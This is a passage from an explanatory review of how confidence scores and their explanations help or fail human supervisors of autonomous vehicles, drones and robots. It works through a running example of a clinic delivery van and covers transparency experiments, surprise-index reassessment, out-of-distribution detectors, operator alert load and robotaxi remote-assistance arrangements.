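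It also helps explain why the pilots in the icing experiment benefited from updated confidence and these students didn't. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the pilots' system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent of the time when it was low. Pilots could improve their results just by rejecting low-confidence advice, as some reported doing, although this meant also rejecting the quarter of it that was right.

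### Did the explanation make the label more useful?

In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, the full display raised the hit rate by 4 percentage points with either confidence label and had no clear effect on correct rejections with either. The researchers had expected the labels and the display to work together. A "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the charts more carefully and notice if the advice was wrong, so the display should have helped most on missions with that label. A borderline result even suggested that the display improved hit rates slightly less when students had labels than when they had none.

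An earlier experiment with a similar task, by Gegoff and colleagues, did find a combined effect. Before each set of missions, they told participants how reliable the automation was, but they didn't give a confidence level for each recommendation. When reliability was low, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject right advice. When reliability was high, more transparency didn't stop them from accepting wrong advice. Perhaps people check an explanation properly only when they expect errors. If so, a supervisor is most likely to skip the explanation when the score is high, even if the plan is bad.

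*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence scores. In its second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from software called Caskade. Half of them also saw the software's confidence as a percentage. Those students followed its turning advice 75 per cent of the time and the others 72 per cent, which wasn't a significant difference. Trust and safety didn't differ significantly either.

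The scores were again all on one side of 50 per cent, and they understated how much the reliability varied.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turning advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |

A student who saw 78 per cent couldn't have known that the advice was always right in such cases. The scores ranked the cases well, so their discrimination was better than their calibration, but the differences on the screen were small enough to ignore. Averaged over both groups, compliance fell from 81 per cent on easy problems to 64 per cent on hard ones. Students may have been able to judge the difficulty from the ships' paths and the feedback. If so, a score based on difficulty would have told them little.

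Their other experiment tested a simple explanation. The rules students had learned generally favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, so advice to turn left looked like a mistake. When students read in the instructions that Caskade already took the rules into account, they followed correct left-turn advice 61 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent in an earlier study. The clinic's supervisor needs the same kind of reassurance about the closed bridge. However, Caskade's method of choosing a turn had also changed between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for the whole increase.

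### When the operator knows something the planner doesn't

In an influential experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants also supervised several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions or intelligence reports, made the first choice wrong. The task is therefore more like the bridge closure than like a task in which the software miscalculates.

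Each participant used three displays, one showing level 1, one showing levels 1 and 2, and one showing all three levels. Performance and trust rose with the amount of information, and neither workload nor response time increased. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which summarizes the study, adds that participants were best at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they had all three levels. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, correct rejections didn't improve. This may be because operators can easily notice when an explanation omits a fact they have just read elsewhere, whereas finding a miscalculation takes work.

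The third display added forecasts and uncertainty together. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task to separate them. According to the 2018 summary, they compared a display of goals and reasoning with one that added forecasts and another that added both forecasts and uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the most information, and their workload didn't increase, but this time they took longer to respond. Across the three experiments, more transparency made people faster in one, slower in another, and neither faster nor slower in the third.

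In an earlier evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) found that performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but usability appeared to drop. A company that chose a display by asking operators which they liked might therefore reject the one that gives better performance.

The uncertainty in these two lines of research also differed from a confidence score. Tatasciore and colleagues give the example "it is uncertain how fog will affect UV [uncrewed vehicle] speed". Such a message gives the operator a reason to doubt the plan, but no estimate of how likely it is to fail. Their own labels gave such an estimate but didn't explain it.

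More detail doesn't always help. The 2018 summary describes a study by Wright and colleagues in which software recommended route changes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the new route, a short reason such as "Dense Fog ahead" improved their choices and made them less likely to accept advice uncritically. Adding the age of the report, such as "1 hour", removed the benefit. The age should matter, since fog can clear in an hour, but participants may not have known how to use it. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons didn't help overall and seemed to worsen the decisions of people who said they tended to rely on automation.

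### Letting operators choose how much to see

Operators could avoid unwanted detail by asking for the explanation only when they need it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with the same kind of vehicle task and a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. The 73 students in the first experiment and 88 in the second each did 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the full display and 50 with a choice between the two. The researchers thought people would study the full display more carefully if they had asked for it.

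The students chose the full display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though it added no waiting time. In total, 33 of the 161 never asked for it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty before choosing, and asked for more information on the ones they had rated harder. They asked for the full display almost as often on low-risk missions (37 per cent) as on high-risk ones (40 per cent), although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

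Having the choice didn't significantly improve participants' sensitivity compared with either fixed display. This is a poor sign for screens that let operators open a label for more detail, because operators have to recognise which plans need a closer look. They are least likely to open a plan that looks easy but contains a hidden mistake.

However, these experiments weren't a very strong test of choice, because the full display didn't produce a significant overall gain in sensitivity in either one. Lack of practice may be part of the reason, since a chart of nine or ten quantities takes some learning. In the second experiment, there was no difference between the displays in the first block, but in the last block students with the full display were better at telling right advice from wrong than those with the basic display.

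Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across all six, the full display raised hit rates and sensitivity, shortened decisions and reduced workload, but it didn't improve correct rejections and it increased the bias towards agreeing. The 2024 experiment's pattern was therefore typical of this task, though all six experiments came from one research group and used much the same display.

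An explanation may also need to come with a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people additional information with or without advice about which vehicle to choose. People seemed to examine the information more closely without advice, but it improved their decisions only when they had advice. Checking a proposed answer may be easier than working one out from the same charts. For the van, this suggests that the planner should still recommend a route as well as show the supervisor its calculations.

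### Explanations that people like

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared probability scores directly with other kinds of explanation. Their 286 online participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual robot. The robot's suggestions were wrong on five of the 14 questions in the main task. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none.

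In a 30-question survey with a maximum score of 210, participants rated how well they understood and could use the explanations. The table gives the average score for each kind of explanation.

| What participants saw with the suggestion | Average rating |
|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer (counterfactual) | 177 |
| Similar past cases | 172 |
| A sentence naming the most important fact | 170 |
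| The importance of each fact | 167 |
| The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| A decision tree | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
| The probability of each answer | 145 |

Explanations that gave probabilities scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, but not significantly lower than no explanation. This may be partly because of where the numbers came from or how they were presented. A sentence giving percentages of experts scored 21 points higher than a table of the software's probabilities, even though both amount to a percentage for each answer.

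We can infer little about people's decisions from their ratings. Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, trust or how often people followed the suggestions. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

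The explanations were also unlikely to expose a bad suggestion. The researchers wrote them by hand, and when a suggestion was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported the wrong answer. In the vehicle task, by contrast, students could check a missing rain symbol against the map. An explanation that only supports the recommendation gives the operator more to read but no way to find an error.

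### Explaining the advice is different from explaining the score

Nearly all of these explanations concern the advice. The bar charts in the 2024 experiment showed why the Recommender preferred one vehicle, not why it was only somewhat confident. Nothing about a mission could have explained its confidence label, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, in proportions that made the figures of 60 and 90 per cent accurate on average. A "somewhat confident" mission wasn't necessarily harder or foggier than any other.

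The fog messages in the experiments by Mercado, Stowers and their colleagues come closer, because they give a source of doubt, but participants had no score for the messages to explain. Silva and colleagues gave people either probabilities or another kind of explanation, never both. The studies discussed earlier have the same gap. The doughnut truck's dispatchers saw grades without the conditions behind them, and the concepts that helped people predict Motional's car explained its choice of trajectory, not its confidence. Le and colleagues did explain a model's confidence, but they didn't test whether people made better decisions with the explanations.

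None of these studies isolates how explaining a confidence score affects an operator's decisions. The 2024 experiment supports a narrower claim, that explaining the advice helped more than a two-level confidence label when both labels favoured accepting the advice and the operator could check the facts herself.

To isolate the effect of explanations, a study would need to show every operator the same score and only half of them the reasons for it. The vehicle task would need few changes. The Recommender could calculate its confidence from the conditions in each mission, and the label for operators who see the reasons could read "somewhat confident: effect of rain on fuel uncertain". Students have 25 seconds to decide and four conditions to check on the map, so knowing which to check first might help them catch some of the wrong advice that the bar charts alone didn't help them find.

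## When is a well-explained score still wrong?

A lorry has dropped a load of timber across the road to the clinic, and nobody has reported it. The van's planner simulates the trip 100 times on a map that shows the road clear. The van arrives within the hour in 96 of those runs, so the supervisor sees a confidence of 0.96, with light traffic and a dry road given as the reasons. Both reasons accurately reflect how the planner reached its score, but the van can't get past the timber.

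Feature attribution can't reveal the problem, because timber isn't one of the conditions in the planner's world model. A search for counterfactuals might correctly find that heavy rain would bring the score below 0.70, but that wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suggesting the ring road doesn't help because, as with the closed bridge, the planner scores both routes in the same model. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 makes the score more precise but doesn't correct it.

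The company's records may not show it either. Suppose unreported debris blocks one trip in 200 and the planner is otherwise perfectly calibrated. Then 95.5 per cent of trips that score 0.96 will arrive on time, and the company would need about 6,000 trips with that score to detect the difference. Calibration is an average over many trips, so a well-calibrated score can still be badly wrong about a particular trip.

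An explanation might still help someone who suspects a particular fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a misleading signal, such as a blurred background, and applied feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of the training examples. These methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, and attribution could also point to a signal the model wasn't using. The models weren't driving planners, but a missing hazard should be even harder to find, because none of the planner's score can be attributed to it.

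*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these explanations may work after all. Its method compares explanations of a flawed model with explanations of a sound one, but a supervisor has only the planner and no sound model to compare it with.

### What is the planner wrong about?

The timber is a missing hazard, and a planner can miss one even when its cameras are pointing at it. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes a planner built for roadworks and tests it in simulated towns using F1, a measure that combines the share of real items a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct (1 is perfect). For lanes, F1 fell from 0.97 in familiar towns to 0.50 in unfamiliar ones. For work zones, it was 0.08 in one unfamiliar town. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers lowered the confidence required to report a work zone from 0.30 to 0.03, so the network had detected some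 of the work zones but discarded them as too uncertain. If the clinic van's software did the same, its explanation of a low score on a street full of roadworks would attribute none of the low score to them.

A well-explained score can still be wrong when the map is complete but the road or vehicle behaves differently from the model, for example because the road is icy or the brakes are worn. *ELLIPSE* (2026) warns that a robot's learned model can stay overconfident in conditions unlike those in its training data. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models in simulation and found that they still relied on patterns in their training data and simulator.

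The software can also get the task wrong. Suppose the company serves two clinics and the planner has picked the wrong one. The traffic forecast is right, the van drives exactly as predicted, and the score of 0.96 accurately predicts its arrival, but at the wrong clinic. An operator won't find this error by comparing the world model with the road, but might find it by reading the address on the screen.

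A stale score was right when the planner computed it, but the road has changed since then. Even if the vehicle has detected the change, nothing has prompted the software to rerun the simulations. Recomputing the score fixes this if the new information has reached the world model. Deciding when to recompute is hard because each assessment takes time.

### The surprise index

The vehicle's own observations offer one way to check the world model. The surprise index compares what happened with what the model predicted, by adding up the probabilities of every outcome that the model considered less likely than the one observed:

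SI(e) = the sum of p(x) over all outcomes x with p(x) < p(e)

Suppose the van's model predicts where it will be ten minutes after leaving.

| Position after ten minutes | Predicted probability | Surprise index if observed |
|---|---|---|
| Past the bridge | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.40 |
| On the bridge | 0.25 | 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 |
| In the queue before the bridge | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Still on the high street | 0.03 | 0 |

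Despite the name, a lower value means a more surprising observation. With a threshold of 0.05, the software would respond if the van was in the queue or still on the high street. The model gives those two positions a combined probability of 0.15, so even if the model were perfectly accurate, the software would raise a false alarm on 15 per cent of trips. If the model's prediction were a smooth bell curve, the false alarm rate would equal the threshold, 5 per cent.

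The index isn't the probability that the model is right. The most likely position in the table has an index of only 0.40. If the four positions each had a probability of 0.25, they would all have an index of zero, because none is less likely than the others.

The index also depends on how widely the model spreads its predictions. A model that spreads them widely will rarely produce a low index, even if it is poor. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) makes a similar compromise in a detector for robots. It divides each prediction error by the model's uncertainty estimate, so the same error counts for less when the estimate is high. This is sensible if the estimate is accurate, but one that is always high could hide a real fault.

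### Reassessing when the index drops

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) use the surprise index to decide when to recompute a robot's confidence. Before the robot starts a task, their algorithm simulates the task, reports a confidence score and stores the predicted position for each moment. During the task, it calculates the index for each quantity it monitors. If the lowest value falls below a threshold, the algorithm simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, reports the new confidence to the supervisor and replaces the stored predictions.

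*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested an earlier version on a simulated delivery robot in a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The robot chose whichever of three destinations it was most confident of reaching. In some runs, the craters and dust moved after ten steps, but the robot's map stayed the same. Across 100 attempts, robots that reassessed their confidence made significantly more deliveries than robots that kept their first choice. When nothing moved, the two did equally well. Apart from the missing obstacles, the robot's world model matched the simulation exactly, so its error was much smaller than a real vehicle would face.

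That robot monitored the number of craters and dust zones within ten squares, so it could react before reaching them. In the 2024 tests, the robot monitored its own position. A van that monitored its own position would get no warning about the timber until it had slowed or stopped in front of it.

The 2024 tests used a ground robot in a 4-by-10-metre area. It drove over rough ground that its model included, over rough ground that its model left out, and up to a wall that its model left out. Over 20 simulated runs of each kind, the index was significantly lower in the two cases where the model was wrong. A real robot showed the same pattern with sandbags and a cardboard box, though markers on the obstacles helped its camera identify them and laboratory cameras tracked its position.

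The researchers then tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1 on a simulated course with rough ground followed by a wall. Calculating the index took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment of only ten simulated runs took about 46 seconds. Higher thresholds led to more reassessments and more accurate scores, but the robot spent more of its time computing. At a threshold of zero, it never reassessed, so it kept its original high confidence even at a wall it couldn't pass.

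Here, "accurate" means only that a reported score was up to date. The researchers compared each score with one they recomputed continually from the same world model, so the test did not measure whether the score matched the robot's real chance of success.

False alarms could cause many unnecessary reassessments. With one check per second and a threshold of 0.05, even an accurate model would trigger about three reassessments a minute for each quantity monitored. In the simulations with different thresholds, the researchers kept the predicted spread of positions at 1 metre or more to guard against an overconfident model. This should prevent many false alarms, but it also delays real ones. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot reassesses only when it is at least about 1.6 metres from its predicted position.

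The human part of the paper was a demonstration in which Conlon supervised ten live runs. A box blocked the robot, which stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". Conlon drove it round the box by remote control and handed back control, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. This shows that the parts work together, but there was no comparison group, and the supervisor had helped to design the system. The researchers say it still needs full studies with human participants.

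The low score also depended on the camera recognising the box. The index dropped because the robot had stopped, but the new simulations predicted failure only because the software had added the box to the world model. If the camera had missed it, the simulations would have started from the same spot with a clear path ahead and returned a high score. The index would soon have dropped again, and the next assessment would have returned another high score. The screen in the demonstration sensibly showed both model quality and confidence, since a supervisor who saw a high score beside a very low index would have reason to doubt the score.

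### Checking the planner's assumptions

A low surprise index shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify it. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which designers write a small program, called a checker, to test each assumption they made when writing the robot's software. In a simulated navigation task, the assumptions included a sharp and up-to-date camera image, obstacles that stay where they are, and wheels that drive straight at the expected speed. A failed check gives the operator a possible reason for the warning, such as too much noise in the camera image.

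The method then corrects the planner's forecast with past experience:

expected total time = time so far + planner's estimate of the time left × η

The factor η comes from past runs in which the checkers gave similar results. Suppose the van has been driving for 20 minutes and its planner expects 30 more. In the five most similar past trips, the remaining part took 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6 times as long as the planner expected. The forecasts for today's trip are therefore 53, 56, 59, 65 and 68 minutes. Three of the five are within the hour, which would give a confidence of 0.6 if all five counted equally, but the method gives closer matches more weight. This calculation uses what happened when the planner's assumptions failed before, which another batch of simulations would not do.

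Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot arm that arranged blocks. In the four mazes of one navigation task, the rate of violated assumptions correlated with how long the run took, at 0.78 to 0.89. The checkers also distinguished successful runs from failures earlier than measures of progress such as average speed did. When the researchers made the camera image noisy a minute into a run, the forecast based on the checkers fell at once. The forecast based on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had made a good start.

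Forecasts that used progress were more accurate when the checkers failed. In one run with the robot arm, a person moved each block as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects didn't work properly, and the forecast based on checkers still predicted success. Forecasts that used progress predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. A van stuck behind timber would also make slow progress, even if its designers hadn't thought of timber.

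In another run, the researchers damaged the robot's wheels. The checkers detected the problem, but the forecast stayed high for a long time because the damage was more severe than in any training run. An operator would have seen a correct warning about the wheels beside a confident prediction of success.

The reason shown on the screen can also be a symptom of a fault elsewhere. Noise in the camera image often made the robot's wheels appear to malfunction, so an operator might order a wheel inspection when the camera needs attention. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to use these checks for explanations.

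Writing the checkers takes a lot of effort. The navigation software had about 1,100 lines of code, and the code for assessing it had more than 2,700. The researchers think the method could be hard to apply to autonomous driving.

### Assessing the assessment

A second model can estimate whether the first forecast is correct. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, give this model four inputs: how far current conditions are from the most similar training examples, how certain the first forecast is, how much of the expected total time has passed, and how much of the task the robot has completed. The distance from training examples should help in cases like the damaged wheels, where the first forecast was not based on any relevant experience.

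| Model | Calibration error, navigation | Discrimination, navigation | Calibration error, robot arm | Discrimination, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| First forecast with more training data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Second model | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The discrimination figure of 0.774 measures how well the first forecast separates successful runs from failed ones, while the figure of 0.948 measures how well the second model separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The two aren't directly comparable, so the rise doesn't show that the system became better at identifying which tasks would succeed.

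The calibration figures are easier to interpret, but Platt calibration, a simpler method, did about as well. It fits a curve from the stated confidence to the observed results, and it also reduced the error to 0.7 per cent in the navigation task. Unlike the second model, though, it can't pick out individual forecasts that deserve less confidence, because it can't change which runs score higher than others.

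Two scores would probably confuse an operator. Since a task either succeeds or fails, the software could combine them. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of success is 30 per cent. Cao and colleagues leave how best to combine the two assessments to future work. They trained and tested the models on the same kinds of trouble, such as camera noise and altered wheel speeds, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would perform on faults that nobody has simulated.

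### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

For road vehicles, several recent methods look for situations unlike those in the training data. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor the vehicle's forecasts of where other road users will go. Their detector compares each forecast with what happened and keeps a running total of the evidence:

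new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + ln(g / f)]

Here f and g are how likely an error of that size is in familiar and unfamiliar traffic, respectively. One odd moment adds only a little to the total, but a series of large errors pushes it over the alarm threshold.

Guo and Su found that forecasting errors in familiar traffic fall into a low group and a high group, and that the vehicle switches between them as it drives. Forecasts tend to be good on a quiet motorway and much worse at a busy junction. With a separate threshold for each group, their detector had a discrimination of 0.93 with one forecasting model and 0.95 with another. A version that treated all familiar traffic alike scored 0.87 and 0.89. The two-threshold detector took about 8 time steps to raise the alarm when the expected errors in unfamiliar traffic were known, and about 12 when they weren't.

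The detector might seem less useful to an operator than these results suggest. Unfamiliar situations were rare in the tests, and averaged over the possible alarm settings, only about 11 per cent of alarms were genuine with one forecasting model and 20 per cent with the other. The researchers also created the unfamiliar cases by altering recorded movements in ways designed to cause large errors, which the detector responds to. The timber might not set it off at all, because timber lies still and the detector would have to pick up other drivers braking or swerving around it.

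Wintel and colleagues suggest using the spread of their planner's candidate trajectories to find rare and potentially dangerous situations in driving data. This is useful to developers, but all the candidates can fail to account for the same hazard.

A surprising observation can also mean that a sensor is broken. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model to suppress sensor data that doesn't fit the model's predictions, which kept simulated vehicles stable when their sensors failed. But timber doesn't fit the predictions either, so a filter like this might remove evidence of a real hazard. Comparing several sensors should help, because timber ought to show up in more than one.

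### A second opinion from outside the planner

An independent system can judge the scene without using the planner's world model. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose running a vision-language model beside the driving software to watch for hazards that depend on context and trigger a safe handover when it finds one. They cut the time for each check to about half a second, fast enough to run once or twice per second. However, one way of compressing the model for speed made it miss most of the hazards.

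Several of the same researchers later tested whether such a model can assess a vehicle's actions (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*). The model first receives a short video that ends before the vehicle's decisive action and determines whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares this with what the vehicle did. It was correct on 83.0 per cent of 235 clips, compared with 74.5 per cent when it assessed each video in a single step.

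The overall figure obscures a serious weakness in detecting ignored hazards. One variant of the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the vehicle ignored a real hazard, such as timber in its path. When the model identified the right action, the comparison was almost always correct, so the main difficulty was working out what the scene required. A typical clip took 47 seconds to process, and all the clips were computer-generated. Real vehicles can have this problem too. Adejumo and colleagues cite a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them drive onto a flooded road.

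### Hazards the vehicle has already detected

Better detection wouldn't prevent every failure. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions involving two learned planners. In about 96 per cent of each planner's collisions, the software had detected the other road user beforehand. Half the scenes with a road user approaching from the side ended in a collision, even though detection was most reliable in those scenes. A check for missing objects would have found nothing wrong, as with the planner that ignored a cyclist its perception system had detected.

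The better test in such cases is whether the plan is still safe given the information the vehicle has. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for the uncertainty of its forecasts when it makes this check. It detected 87.6 per cent of the cases that required a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The rate at which it wrongly accepted a plan as valid rose from 2.70 per cent overall to 5.14 per cent at junctions with a blocked view.

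The clinic's supervisor has a harder problem, because she approves the trip before the van leaves. The van's sensors can't detect the timber yet, its position matches the model, and its progress matches the planner's prediction. The van will already be on the blocked road when it first observes anything that could lower the 0.96.

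## How should explained scores be used in supervising vehicles?

The best explanation of a confidence score depends on when the supervisor has to decide. The clinic's supervisor will still be on duty when the van reaches the timber, but she will have much less time to read than when she approved the trip.

| Moment | Time available | What the operator can do | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
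| Before the mission | Minutes or hours | Approve, hold, change the standard, ask for a new plan | The main causes of doubt, a chart of outcomes, a few changes that would raise the score |
| During it, in a control room | Seconds or minutes | Look more closely, advise, take over if allowed | One line on what is uncertain, the camera picture, and what the vehicle will do next |
| During it, at the wheel | A second or two | Brake or steer | A sound or symbol she learned beforehand |
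| After it | Hours or weeks | Correct the model, the threshold, the display or the training | Full feature attribution, reruns, a recording |

### Before the mission

The supervisor should set the standard before she looks at the score. Otherwise she could keep moving the deadline until the score looked good, whether or not the clinic had agreed to wait. Once the standard is set, she has time to compare routes, look at the late runs and tell the planner about the closed bridge.

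Operators may have to do nearly all their supervision of an underwater vehicle at this stage. Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues (2025) are developing a tool for these operators, described in *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*. An interface they call a task-bot helps the operator specify the mission, then explains the plan and lets her explore alternatives. Help with the specification could prevent errors like sending the van to the wrong clinic, which explaining the route would not fix. The paper demonstrates the tool with a worked example, which can't show whether operators catch more mistakes when they use it.

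Operators of small drones also need good advice before launch, partly because they may have little training. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* notes that soldiers need only ten days of training to fly the Raven, a portable drone much like the simulated one in the study. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an operator questions the drone before take-off. If she learns that it is very unlikely to visit four targets, she can ask about three, then decide whether to wait for calmer weather.

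She might also ask whether the drone will reach its first target within 20 seconds. Confidence was "very good" in both calm air and wind, and the average times were nearly the same, at 17 and 16 seconds. But the times varied twice as much in the wind, and on some runs the drone reached the target only near the end of the minute. These late arrivals are hard to reconcile with the perfect score the paper reports for any limit above 20 seconds. An operator with a tight schedule would do better to look at the spread of times than at the label.

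The study doesn't show how accurate the reports are. The researchers produced the reports by running the mission in a simulator and didn't compare them with separate flights, real or simulated. Confidence falls when the wind rises, as it should, but the results don't show how often a drone with "very good" confidence would succeed over a real field. The study also didn't involve any operators.

Computing time could also be a problem on longer missions, since a Raven can fly for more than an hour. If the 47 seconds needed for a one-minute mission grew in proportion to flight time, an hour's flight would take 47 minutes to assess. That may be acceptable the evening before a survey, but not when a fire crew urgently needs to know what is over the next hill.

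The supervisor can also use the simulations to decide when to check on the van. Suppose the van is past the bridge after 20 minutes in 80 per cent of the runs, and it arrives on time in 95 per cent of those runs but only 20 per cent of the others. The overall score is still 0.8, but if she checks the map after 20 minutes, she can tell whether the score should now be 0.95 or 0.2.

At the first set of prices, sending the van at 0.8 and not intervening is worth 0 on average. If she can still send a courier with a duplicate load at 20 minutes, at a total cost of 15, and does so whenever the van is late to the bridge, the average rises to 3. If the timber lay before the bridge, this check would also detect the delay it caused, even though the planner had no information about it. The check is a simple manual version of event-triggered reassessment.

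### During the mission: how many alerts?

A remote operator supervising a whole fleet can't watch every score, so the software has to alert her when one drops. Suppose 2 per cent of situations need her help, and a low-score alert goes off in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 situations, she would get 18 real alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in six would be real.

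A stricter threshold might catch 70 per cent of the real cases with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. She would then get about 34 alerts, of which 14 are real. This spares her 78 false alarms but misses four more situations that needed her. The stricter threshold is better only if missing one of those situations does less harm than about 20 unnecessary checks. That is probably true when a parcel might be late, but it isn't when a car might hit someone, so in that case the company has to accept many false alarms and make them quick to dismiss.

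Her time is the other limit. If she supervises 20 vehicles and each raises an alert every ten minutes on average, she gets about two alerts a minute. At 25 seconds each, she is busy for 50 seconds of every minute, or 83 per cent of the time. Because alerts don't arrive at even intervals, some will come while she is still handling another. The table's figures hold if alerts arrive at random and all take equally long to handle.

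| Arrangement | Time busy | Average wait before she starts on an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles, 25 seconds per alert | 83% | 62 seconds |
| The same, with 5 seconds more reading | 100% | Keeps growing |
| The same, with 5 seconds less reading | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 10 vehicles, 25 seconds per alert | 42% | 9 seconds |
| 20 vehicles, stricter threshold, 25 seconds per alert | 24% | 4 seconds |

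Adding one sentence to each explanation could therefore take up all the operator's spare time, while removing a sentence could reduce the wait by two thirds. An explanation can also save time if it helps her recognise false alarms. If she could dismiss those in 10 seconds and still spent 25 on real alerts, she would be busy only 41 per cent of the time. However, she might get used to dismissing alerts and dismiss a real one.

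Fog over the whole city could lower 20 vehicles' scores at once. The last vehicle in the queue would then wait nearly eight minutes, even though the average rate of alerts looked reasonable. Twenty separate explanations about fog would waste the operator's time. The software should group them into one message that starts with the vehicles that can't safely wait.

### Too many drones explaining themselves

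*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied this kind of overload with drones that search for missing people. A drone that detects mist might fly lower and slower, and the display explains why. In an early design exercise with 26 students, 83 per cent couldn't understand or check all the events happening at once.

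The researchers then shortened the explanations to a note on the map beside each drone that described the event and the drone's response. A larger box with video frames appeared only if the drone's confidence was below a threshold. They showed five recorded missions of about 90 seconds each to 78 online workers, who watched one each, and to seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

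When two events happened at once, 64 per cent of the workers understood both with short notes, compared with 48 per cent with the detailed boxes. Only about 16 people on average watched each recording, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the participants' comments also suggest an advantage for short notes. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone.

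Showing detail only when confidence is low saves reading time, but it hides the evidence when a drone makes a mistake with high confidence. This happened in the recording with short notes, where one drone reported mist that wasn't there with high confidence. In another recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person, and five of the seven experienced participants accepted the mistake. A better rule would also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. For example, a drone that stops searching to follow a supposed person should show the picture even if its confidence is high.

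Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. The experiment can't establish this, because every recording included some explanation. It does show that people often failed to check. When two drones reported events, only about 20 per cent of the workers said they had looked at both video streams.

The paper recommends limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information because participants correctly reported about four details on average. That is a rough basis for a rule, but four is a sensible target. For the van, these four pieces might be where the problem is, what caused it, what the van will do next and how long the supervisor has to answer.

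The display worked well when it plainly showed what the drone needed. After a mechanical failure, a drone's status changed to "Needs Human Control" and an icon of a handheld controller blinked. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

### How robotaxi companies use remote help

Companies that run driverless vehicles already have people answering requests like these. In early 2026, seven US companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Markey. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff can inform or advise its driverless trucks but can't drive them. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. The other companies described somewhat different limits.

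| Company | What remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's usual behaviour |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's proposed plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, move the car a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
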